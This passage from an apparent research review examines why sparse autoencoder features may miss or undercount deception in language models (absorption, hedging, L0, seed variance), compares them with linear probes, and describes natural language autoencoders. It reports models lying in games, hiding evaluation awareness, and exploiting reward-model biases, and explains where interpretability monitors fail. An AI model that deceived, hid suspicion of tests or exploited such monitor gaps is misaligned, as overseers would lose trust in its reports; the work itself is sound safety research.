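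A safety-relevant feature that appears in dictionaries trained on different datasets is less likely to be an artifact of one dataset. But a feature that appears in only one dictionary may still be real, because the concept might be rare in the other dataset.

### Knowing what to add

Needing to oversample a concept weakens one of the main arguments for using SAEs in safety work. Templeton and colleagues say that a dictionary is trained once and yields millions of features, which researchers can then search with a few prompts. A linear probe, by contrast, may need a new dataset for each concept. Templeton and colleagues also value SAEs for finding things that nobody thought to look for. A dictionary loses much of both advantages if it contains a feature only after someone collects examples of the concept.

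Kissane and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They had hoped to train an SAE once and reuse it for any task, but their results made this seem much less likely.

How much researchers need to know in advance varies, though. In the refusal experiment, they only had to choose chat data. Nobody selected refusals or harmful requests for the SAE's training data, and the dictionary could equally have revealed some other behavior common in conversations. Choosing a setting, such as chat or work with software tools, leaves more room for unexpected findings than choosing a behavior, as Anthropic did with biological weapons.

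Training examples of deception are harder to find than examples of refusal. Chat datasets contain many refusals, but deliberate lies by an assistant are presumably much rarer and harder to recognize. Web text would mostly add stories and articles about lying, which existing dictionaries already cover to some extent. Researchers could add transcripts from deception games or from models trained to misbehave. They wouldn't have to label each lie, because SAE training doesn't use labels, but the transcripts would have to contain enough lies.

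Features learned from such transcripts might also be too specific. A model told to bluff in a game may represent bluffing differently from misleading its own user, and a dictionary trained on games might have a feature only for bluffing. Muhamed and colleagues similarly warn that unrepresentative starting examples could produce an SAE that misses relevant concepts or inherits the examples' biases.

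The tilted loss avoids some of this problem because it emphasizes whatever the SAE reconstructs badly, so no one has to choose a topic. However, the behavior must still occur somewhere in the training text. The extra emphasis could also go to garbled text or odd formatting, if those are the tokens the SAE reconstructs worst.

A deception feature would activate more often on the enriched text because researchers had added so much deception to it. To learn how often the feature activates in normal use, they would need to run the new dictionary on ordinary conversations.

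## Can the method itself make a common concept look rare?

It can. A concept that occurs on one token in 1,000 may have a feature that activates on only one in 3,000, because narrower features activate on the other cases instead. Researchers have demonstrated such effects mostly with spelling and artificial data, where they know the right answer. None of these experiments measured how often a deception feature activates, so applying their results to deception is an inference.

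Anything that lowers a feature's sensitivity while its specificity stays high will make the concept look rarer than it is, according to the earlier equation for activation frequency.

### Splitting

When ten narrow features replaced one deception feature in the earlier example, each had a sensitivity of only 10%.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple real case from a Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. The dictionary splits the concept "starts with L" into two features, one for lowercase "l" and one for uppercase "L". To detect such splits, the researchers trained a classifier on the best single feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra feature raised the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. Splits were more common in dictionaries with a low L0.

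This kind of splitting is easy to correct for by counting the tokens on which either feature is active. It would be harder to correct for with deception, because researchers would need labeled examples to run the same test. The separate features might also have labels such as "forged documents" or "extramarital affairs", which a search for "deception" would miss.

### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still exists and still looks general. Suppose that on a token about fraud, the model's activation is the sum of a deception direction and a fraud direction, which are perpendicular and have length 1. An SAE can rebuild it exactly with two features or with one feature that points along the sum. Under the L1 penalty described earlier, which multiplies each strength by the length of the feature's direction, the costs are

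$$\text{two features: } \lambda(1+1) = 2\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{one combined feature: } \lambda\sqrt{1^2+1^2} \approx 1.41\lambda$$

Representing fraud with one active feature instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty, so training favors a fraud feature that includes the deception direction and a deception feature that does not activate on fraud.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial concepts and an SAE with four features, enough for every concept. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed the data so that one concept, present in 5% of inputs, occurred only alongside a broader one, present in 25%. The feature for the broader concept stopped activating whenever the narrower one was present. That feature would therefore activate on only 20% of inputs, although its concept was still present in 25%.

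The researchers looked for absorption in a real model by testing spelling, because software can check the first letter of any word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters, then a new word, and the model had to give the new word's first letter. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations at the new word, then found the SAE feature that best matched each probe.

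In a dictionary of about 16,000 features at layer 3, feature 6510 seemed to represent words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", even though the probe recognized the S and the model could spell the word. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But its activation on "short" was about five times as strong as feature 6510's on other words, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510 did on those words.

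The researchers then tested whether the model used that contribution. Switching off feature 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other feature. After they removed the probe's direction from feature 1085, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. These results show that the "short" feature had absorbed the concept "starts with S".

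### A deception feature with gaps

The same process could affect a deception feature. Suppose that 1,000 of every million tokens express deception (an invented figure), and that the dictionary also has features for fraud and espionage.

| Kind of deception | Tokens per million | Features active without absorption | Features active with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 400 | Deception, fraud | Fraud |
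| Espionage | 250 | Deception, espionage | Espionage |
| Everything else | 350 | Deception | Deception |

Absorption reduces the deception feature's activation rate from 1,000 tokens per million to 350, or about 1 in 2,900. Its sensitivity falls to 35%, but its specificity stays at 100%. Every passage that activates it is about deception, so reading those passages would not reveal the tokens it misses. Counting the tokens that activate the fraud and espionage features would restore the correct total, but only if someone knew to include them.

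The gaps in a real feature's activations may be less orderly. In the spelling experiment, the absorbing features often stood for individual words, so a deception feature might activate on "swindled" but not on "embezzled".

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. To calculate the absorption rate, they took the words the probe classified correctly and measured the share on which no feature for the letter activated and one other feature clearly supplied the missing information. The rate was higher in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in SAEs with a lower L0. It probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out cases in which several features absorb the concept together or the main feature is only weakened. The metric also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved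 the spelling information to another token.

More training data doesn't clearly reduce absorption. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million tokens. The SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than those trained on all 500 million tokens.

A feature can also fail to activate even when no other feature has absorbed its concept. In a TopK SAE with *k* set to 64, a deception feature with the 65th-highest score on a token is inactive, even if its encoder clearly detects deception. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this rank interference. It should be easier to diagnose than absorption, because the feature's score is still positive before the TopK rule sets it to zero. An SAE with plain ReLU doesn't have this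 problem, because whether a feature activates doesn't depend on the other features' scores.

### Too few features

A dictionary that is too small can distort features in another way. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single feature on data containing two artificial concepts. When the concepts were independent, the feature matched the more common one exactly. When the second concept occurred only with the first, the feature also included about a quarter as much of the second as of the first. When the concepts tended not to occur together, the feature included a negative amount of the second.

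The researchers call this hedging. The reconstruction error is squared, so rebuilding both concepts imperfectly can produce a smaller error than rebuilding one perfectly and ignoring the other. A stronger L1 penalty prevented hedging between weakly correlated concepts, but not between concepts that tended to exclude each other.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| What in the loss causes it | The sparsity penalty | The reconstruction error |
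| How the concepts must be related | One occurs only when the other does | Any correlation, positive or negative |
| Where the second concept is | In a feature of its own | Mixed into the first concept's feature |
| Effect of a larger dictionary | Worse | Better |

To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and continued training. If the old features had contained parts of the concepts that the new ones represent, their directions should shift along the new features' directions. The researchers measured this shift and subtracted the shift along random directions. The remaining shift was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but it didn't reach zero even with 65,536.

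Hedging could make deception look either more common or rarer. If deception often occurs with crime, a deception feature might include some of the crime direction and activate on armed robberies. If deception is unusual in computer code, the feature might include a negative amount of the code direction. Suppose that amount is −0.25, and that on some token the model represents deception with strength 1 and code with strength 4. The feature's score is then

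$$1 - 0.25 \times 4 = 0$$

and the feature is inactive. A feature like this could activate normally on spy novels but miss a coding assistant concealing a mistake.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but make hedging worse. They contain a series of nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation by itself. This encourages the smallest dictionaries to keep general features intact, but they are also small enough for hedging to occur. Chanin and colleagues improved the balance between the two problems by changing how much each nested dictionary counts in the loss, but both problems remained.

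### The wrong number of active features

If researchers lower L0 from 200 to 50 and the number of alive features stays the same, the average feature activates a quarter as often on the same text.

L0 also affects what the features represent. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created artificial data with 50 correlated concepts, averaging 11 per input. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 18, some features mixed several concepts, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture.

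The usual way of comparing SAEs, by their error at the same L0, would not have revealed this. At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary with the correct directions had 4.88, so researchers choosing the lowest error would have rejected the correct one.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it from how similar a dictionary's features are, since features that mix the same concepts should point in similar directions. They also tested how well small sets of features classified text. Using both methods, they estimated that the correct L0 was around 200 for dictionaries of 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Many open SAEs, including some for large models, have an L0 below 100. The SAE with the Gemma 2 9B secrecy feature discussed earlier has an L0 of 114, which may also be too low.

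The estimate of 200 is rough. For one Gemma layer, similarity was almost equally low across a wide range of L0 values, and the researchers recommend the similarity measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong. In the spelling experiment, first-letter features were cleanest at a lower L0, about 25–50 in the earlier layers and 50–100 in the later ones. Chanin and colleagues caution against treating those values as optimal because the results varied by letter. The best L0 may differ between concepts, in which case no single setting would suit the whole dictionary.

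The spelling results also show how L0 can bias a frequency. First-letter features tended to have high specificity and low sensitivity at a low L0, and the reverse at a high L0. A low-L0 feature with 95% specificity and 50% sensitivity would activate about 0.53 times as often as the concept occurs. A high-L0 feature with those two values swapped would activate 1.9 times as often as the concept occurs, so the same concept would look 3.6 times as common in the high-L0 dictionary.

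### Curved concepts

An SAE might use many narrow features to cover one common concept represented as a circle, leaving fewer features for rarer concepts. If 24 features divide the circle, each is active on only a small part of it and looks rare, even though the concept is common.

Michaud and colleagues worked out when this would become a serious problem. Suppose concept *i* occurs with frequency *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, and that an SAE with *n*<sub>*i*</sub> features for it has a loss of *n*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>−β</sup> whenever it occurs. A small β means that extra features help only slightly but never stop helping. The average loss is

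$$\sum_i p_i\, n_i^{-\beta}$$

With a fixed total number of features, this is lowest when one more feature would help every concept equally, which requires

$$n_i \propto p_i^{\,1/(1+\beta)}$$

Now suppose concept frequency falls with rank as *i*<sup>−(1+α)</sup>. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts with a feature grows in proportion to the dictionary size *N*. If β is smaller than α, it grows only like

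$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

For example, if α is 0.5 and β is 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large represents only five times as many concepts. The most common concept takes up about a third of the features, however large the dictionary is.

That value of β is possible for some shapes. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for artificial concepts lying on the surface of a sphere in six to eight dimensions. For some of these, adding features kept reducing the loss up to at least 10,000 features. On the more realistic shapes mentioned earlier, extra features soon stopped reducing it.

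Features crowded onto one curve should point in almost the same direction, so the researchers looked for such neighbors in Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. They found few. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 features had a neighbor with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In a dictionary of 262,000 features, none of these neighbors activated on a sample of more than 250 million tokens. Near-identical directions were more common in an SAE for an image model, but those may simply have been duplicates. Curved concepts are therefore a possible cause of missing safety-relevant features, but there is little sign of extreme crowding in language models.

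### A different random start

SAE training starts from random values, and changing only those values can produce a substantially different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same text in the same order but with different random seeds. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

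Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, while dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one were absent from the other eight.

Many of the unshared features had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically generated label predicted its activations well. The most similar feature in the other SAE seemed to respond to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

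The most frequent features appeared in all nine dictionaries, while the least frequent tended to appear in only one. Between these extremes, the relationship was weaker and partly reversed, with many unshared features activating more often than shared ones. A moderately common deception feature therefore might not appear in another dictionary.

If a deception feature were typical of the Llama dictionary, a second training run would have about a 30% chance of producing a close match. A statement such as "the model's deception feature is active on 0.1% of tokens" therefore reflects both the model and the particular training run. Reporting the frequency of the best-matching feature in each of several runs would show how much of the figure is due to chance.

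The overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and for those with more active features, and higher after longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK ones, which may help explain why 94% of features matched in the GPT-2 experiment described earlier. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries also used an L1 penalty, but they are so much larger than any in this study that their overlap is hard to guess.

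Similar features in several Gemma Scope dictionaries are weaker evidence than they seem, because every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned this from Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

Some of the disagreement may come from too little training. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference SAE's after 5 million tokens, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that the individual features are reproducible.

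The disagreement may also matter less than it appears from the percentages. Gerasimov and colleagues, whom Ghosh and colleagues cite, found that features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small groups of dimensions that recur across seeds. Two SAEs might therefore divide the same part of the activation among different sets of features, so the share of tokens on which at least one feature in a set is active could be more stable than the frequency of any one feature.

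### The same directions, different activations

Even if two SAEs learned identical directions, their activation frequencies could differ. Suppose a dictionary contains the perpendicular directions **a** and **b** and also the directions **a** + **b** and **a** − **b**. Then the same activation has two exact descriptions:

$$3\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b} = 2(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}) + (\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b})$$

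The two descriptions use two features each and share none. If **a** stood for deception, the deception feature would activate in an encoder that used the left description but not in one that used the right.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that for some dictionaries, any encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on some of the data. They also proved that activations are nearly unique if the features that occur together are distinct enough, the data contain varied enough combinations of them, and the reconstruction is good. They modified the standard TopK SAE to meet these conditions more closely, which improved both stability and reconstruction.

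A standard encoder may also compute poor activations for a good dictionary, because it computes them in a single step. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond SAEs*, using artificial data with known concepts. A ReLU SAE with about 3,000 features learned directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true ones, but the correlation between its activation strengths and the true strengths was 0.83. When they kept the dictionary fixed and calculated the best activations separately for each input, the correlation rose to 0.98.

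Recovery became much worse as the number of concepts and the number of SAE features increased together. With about 12,000 of each, the average similarity to the true directions was only 0.37 for the ReLU SAE and 0.18 for a TopK SAE. Recovery was also worse when some concepts were much rarer than others, as they are in real text.

Choi and colleagues then used the slower, input-by-input calculation throughout training. Their method recovered the concepts and their strengths almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. On two language models and two vision models, its dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent between seeds, and its activation strengths 35.9% more consistent, than the average of six existing SAE designs. In the artificial data, methods whose runs agreed also tended to recover the true concepts. Agreement between runs is therefore useful evidence that a feature is real, although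 all the runs could share the same error.

### Do the lost features come back?

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. On their theory, splitting and absorption are temporary, and a general feature that disappears as dictionaries grow should return when they grow further. They explain this with a general concept, pet, and two narrower ones, dog and cat:

1. With one feature available for the family, the SAE learns mostly "pet", with a little "dog" and "cat" mixed in. The feature is active on every pet.
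2. With two features, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat". No feature is active on every pet.
3. With three, it can learn separate features for pet, dog and cat, and a general feature is active on every pet again.

They saw this pattern in the spelling features of the embedding model gemini-embedding-2. The table shows how often the best feature for the letter "a" was active on examples with each of four beginnings.

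| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% | 96% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% | 49% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% | 97% |

If the four beginnings were equally common, the concept would look about half as frequent in the middle dictionary as in the other two. That dictionary has separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", and their directions also contain some of the general "a" direction, as expected with absorption.

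The largest dictionary also used 128 active features per input, compared with 32 for the two smaller ones. When the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries 128 as well, they no longer lost general features. The researchers concluded that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active features. This fits the finding that many SAEs have too low an L0, and it suggests that raising L0 might restore a general deception feature with less compute than training a much larger dictionary.

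The researchers tested three families of concepts: word beginnings, places and biological species. On average, dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 features recovered both general and narrow concepts best. The largest Gemini dictionary contained 114,762 pairs in which a narrow feature seemed to belong to a broader one. For example, it had features for food, potatoes and hash browns, and for music, jazz and John Coltrane.

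The result may not extend to deception. Spelling, places and species have clear boundaries, and every jackdaw is a bird. But people disagree about whether a bluff, a tactful omission or a misleading true statement is deceptive, so it is less clear when a deception feature should activate. Results for embeddings of whole texts also may not carry over to SAEs that work on single tokens.

The type of SAE matters too. Peng and colleagues used TopK SAEs, which have no penalty for using all the features they are allowed. An SAE with an L1 penalty can always reduce that penalty by absorbing one concept into another, even if it has enough features for both. In the toy experiment with four concepts and four features, absorption occurred even with a very weak penalty. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries used an L1 penalty, so making them larger might not have restored a general deception feature.

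The evidence from Gemma 2 2B doesn't settle the question. Absorption was worse in Gemma Scope dictionaries of 65,000 features than in those of 16,000, but under Peng and colleagues' theory both sizes could still be in the middle stage, where general features are missing. The theory doesn't specify how large a dictionary has to be to get past that stage in a given model. A direct test would be to train TopK SAEs on a language model's residual stream, varying dictionary size and L0 separately, and check which features are active on labeled examples of deception in general, fraud and espionage. If the theory applies, the general deception feature should become active again on the fraud and espionage examples once dictionary size and L0 are both large enough.

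## Does the model encode concepts that the dictionary misses?

In at least one important case, the model encodes a concept that the dictionary misses. Linear probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B's chat version detect harmful requests almost perfectly, even when unfamiliar jailbreaks disguise them, while SAE features from the same model do worse. The activations contain information that no single feature isolates. Gemma's activations may therefore have contained signs of the lie in the Secret Agenda game, even though the deception features stayed inactive.

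A probe gives each activation **x** a score, **w** · **x**, where **w** is the direction the probe has learned. If **e** is the SAE's reconstruction error on that token, the score splits exactly into three parts:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i) + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}$$

The offset **w** · **c** is the same for every token. The sum is the features' contribution, and **w** · **e** is the reconstruction error's contribution. A concept without its own feature may still be readable from several features together, from the error, or from both.

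### Concepts made of several features

Several features can together specify a concept, as in the New York City example from Templeton and colleagues. Someone looking for such a concept would have to check when all of its features are active.

Checking two features together can be much more precise than checking one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for AI and a feature for concealment are each active on one token in 1,000, independently, so that both are active by chance on one token in a million. Suppose also that both activate whenever text describes an AI hiding its aims, which by the earlier rough estimate happens on one token in 11 million. About 1 in 12 tokens with both features active would then express that idea, compared with about 1 in 11,000 tokens with a given feature active.

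The two features together still don't specify who is doing what, so both could also activate on a sentence about a company hiding its AI from investors.

Detecting harmful intent seems to require several features. In the Google DeepMind experiment on Gemma, Smith and colleagues found that no single feature could separate even the training examples well. Combining five or more closed most of the gap to the linear probe, and about 20 were enough to fit the training set.

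### What the reconstruction leaves out

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied SAE reconstruction error. They use "dark matter" to mean all the variance an SAE fails to explain, whereas Olah used the term for features too rare to find. They ran Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models on text from The Pile and collected about 247,000 activations.

They then fitted a linear map that predicts the error from the activation:

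$$\mathbf{e} \approx \mathbf{B}\,\mathbf{x}$$

About half of the error was predictable in this way. The predictable share ranged from 15% to 72% of the variance and was lower for SAEs with larger dictionaries or a higher L0. These shares are much higher than expected if the errors were random. Engels and colleagues infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large regions of activation space.

The size of the error was even more predictable. A linear probe on the activation explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

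Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, though their errors were smaller overall. For a set of Gemma 2 9B dictionaries with similar L0, multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a constant predicted a larger SAE's error well. If a small dictionary reconstructs a model's activations unusually badly while the model is lying, a larger one would probably do so too. Researchers could check for this weakness by comparing the error on lies and on honest answers.

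Engels and colleagues call the predictable part of the error linear and the rest nonlinear. In the middle layers, the linear part shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant at a fixed L0. The linear part therefore probably contains the features that larger dictionaries would add. To check, the researchers trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and its features were about 5 percentage points more interpretable.

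If the nonlinear part of the unexplained variance stays constant at still larger dictionary sizes, increasing the size alone will not remove it. Improving the encoder by calculating the best activations separately for each input reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

When the researchers added either part of the error back to the SAE's reconstruction, the language model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. But they measured error on ordinary text and didn't look for particular concepts, so their results don't show that the error contains the concept of deception.

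### Linear probes and SAE features on the same activations

The Gemma experiment provides more direct evidence for one safety concept. Smith and colleagues trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. The linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the test prompts.

They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered performance by about 0.002 on test prompts similar to the training data, but on the unfamiliar prompts the drop was 0.048 for the original SAE and 0.039 for one fine-tuned on chat. Some of the information that helps a probe generalize was therefore in the reconstruction error.

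Small groups of SAE features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected SAE features to generalize better than a linear probe, which can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones. They thought a few meaningful features would be less affected by accidental patterns.

They suggest several possible reasons:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no small set of features for it.
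- The model may use a few simple concepts that the SAE has learned badly or missed.
- The dictionary may represent accidental patterns as well as it represents meaningful ones, so a detector built from a few features has no particular reason to prefer the meaningful ones.

Smith and colleagues think a mixture of explanations is likely. Only one of them, that the SAE learned the concepts badly or missed them, would clearly show that the dictionary lacks something the model treats as a concept. A linear probe can find a useful direction even if the model never uses that direction as a unit.

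SAE features did help reveal a flaw in the dataset. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless prompts included questions. They removed this difference before the final comparison. Removing it probably helped the linear probe too, since the probe might otherwise have learned the same shortcut.

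For deception itself, Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, which also found that linear probes outperformed SAE features.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison, using 113 classification tasks such as recognizing front-page headlines, happy tweets and basketball players. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 SAE features whose activations differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They compared these classifiers with five methods that used the model's original activations, including logistic regression, the standard linear probe.

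To keep the comparison fair, they picked the method that did best on validation data for each task, first without SAE classifiers among the options and then with them, and compared the test scores. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE classifiers slightly lowered the average test score.

They expected SAEs to be more useful under harder conditions:

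| Difficulty | Range tested | Average benefit from SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | None |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples in one class | None |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of labels flipped at random | None |
| Changed test data | 8 tasks, such as a switch of language | None, and often worse |

The validation set would have been misleading when labels were wrong or the test data had changed, so the researchers compared an SAE classifier directly with logistic regression.

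Class imbalance is the condition most relevant to deception, which is presumably rare in normal use. But even in the most imbalanced setting, the rarer class made up 5% of the data. That is about 500 times the rate in the earlier hypothetical example, where a model deceives someone in 1 turn in 10,000.

The tasks also differed in how many features they needed. A classifier that recognized the phrase "living room" in altered text did better with only the most relevant feature than with eight. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that a classifier that recognized whether a historical figure was a politician needed all eight.

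The study's main comparison used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B for every task because the ordinary methods did best there. This is a weakness, since some concepts might have cleaner features at another layer. However, the researchers repeated their core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They also wanted SAEs to succeed, and in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* they describe repeatedly finding promising results for SAEs that disappeared once they tried a stronger alternative.

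### Steering from one or two examples

Templeton and colleagues had reported the opposite pattern. They took seven cases in which steering with a feature had worked and one or two positive and negative examples were enough to find the feature. They then built a steering direction from the same examples by subtracting the model's average activation on the negative examples from its average on the positive ones.

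| Case | Feature | Direction from examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Worked | Worked about as well |
| Agreement | Worked | Worked about as well |
| Secrecy | Worked | Failed |
| Sycophancy | Worked | Failed |
| Code errors | Worked | Failed |
| Self-improving AI | Worked | Failed |
| Developing methamphetamine | Worked | Failed |

The features scored perfectly because of how the researchers chose the cases, so the score isn't evidence of how often features work in general. The failures of the example-based directions are more informative, although the researchers adjusted the steering strength by hand and judged the results informally. They also couldn't tell what these directions represented from the text that activated them most.

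The small number of examples probably explains much of this. Any two texts differ in many irrelevant ways, such as topic and length. If those differences vary randomly from pair to pair, averaging over *n* pairs partly cancels them. The cosine similarity between the resulting direction and the concept's true direction is then roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r/n}}$$

where *r* is the average squared length of the irrelevant difference in one pair, divided by the squared length of the concept's direction. If *r* is 50, the similarity is 0.14 with one pair, 0.75 with 64 pairs and 0.98 with 1,000.

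An SAE feature doesn't have this problem, because training on a large body of text has already fixed its direction. The examples are only needed to choose which feature to use. This advantage should shrink with more examples. The refusal direction described earlier came from 64 pairs, and removing it prevented almost as many refusals as removing the best SAE feature. Smith and colleagues had thousands of examples, and their linear probe clearly performed better.

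But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, since Kantamneni and colleagues used as few as two examples and still found no average benefit from SAE features. The tasks also differed, and a direction can be good enough for classifying text without being clean enough for steering. Kantamneni and colleagues selected features automatically from the same few examples, whereas Templeton and colleagues could read a feature's label and activating text before choosing it. That extra information may matter most when examples are scarce. A random sample of concepts, instead of seven already known to have working features, might also have included many for which no feature worked.

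A feature is most likely to help detect deception when there are only a few clear examples and a person can check what the feature responds to. With hundreds of reliable examples, a linear probe is the better choice on current evidence.

### Describing an activation in words

An SAE can express only the concepts in its dictionary, and a linear probe detects only the concept it was trained on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that has no fixed list of features and needs no concept labels.

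A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. If the verbalizer *V* writes the description *z* and the reconstructor *R* turns it back into numbers, training minimizes

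$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\mathbf{x})}\Big[\lVert \mathbf{x} - R(z) \rVert^2\Big]$$

This loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The NLA explained about 30–40% of the variance in the activations after this initial training, and 60–80% after the main training.

To check whether the descriptions also became more informative, the researchers used five tests in which they knew roughly what the activation should contain. Scores generally improved with training for three Claude models, though some gains were small. On a classification test, for example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. The tests don't show that an NLA is better than other methods, because a language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all of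 them.

The two halves of an NLA could also have developed a code that people can't read. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. This made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

However, the descriptions contain many false statements, and training didn't make them less common. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the passage never mentioned. Statements about general themes were true more often than specific details, and statements that recurred across neighboring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The researchers could check these patterns only for claims about the text, not for claims about what the model is thinking, which are the ones that matter for detecting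 deception.

#### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test without mentioning it. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a second model grade whether the NLA description at each token referred to an evaluation. They counted the transcript as showing suspicion if any of the 50 descriptions did. On 186 descriptions that two of the researchers graded by hand, the grader model agreed with them 97% of the time.

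This method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding sessions, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers therefore treated a rate of about 5% as noise. The method flagged suspicion above that rate on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any.

Since nobody can observe what the model represented, the researchers tested whether the measurement changed as it should. Steering the model toward awareness of being tested raised the measured suspicion in all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations, although several differences were within the noise.

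These results support using the measurement to compare situations, but not to estimate how often the model suspects a test. In a blackmail scenario, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because only 50 tokens were sampled from a very long response.

#### A concept the SAE missed

The same team also compared an NLA with an SAE directly. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned about these biases from artificial documents describing a fictional Oxford study. One supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes.

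The researchers trained an SAE and an NLA at the same layer on general text that didn't include the artificial documents. They then gave the tools to AI agents and asked them to find the root cause of the model's odd behavior. The SAE revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself. The NLA's descriptions often referred to known reward-model biases and sometimes named the Oxford study. Agents with the NLA could find the root cause without seeing the model's training data, but the SAE didn't reliably improve agents' success rate.

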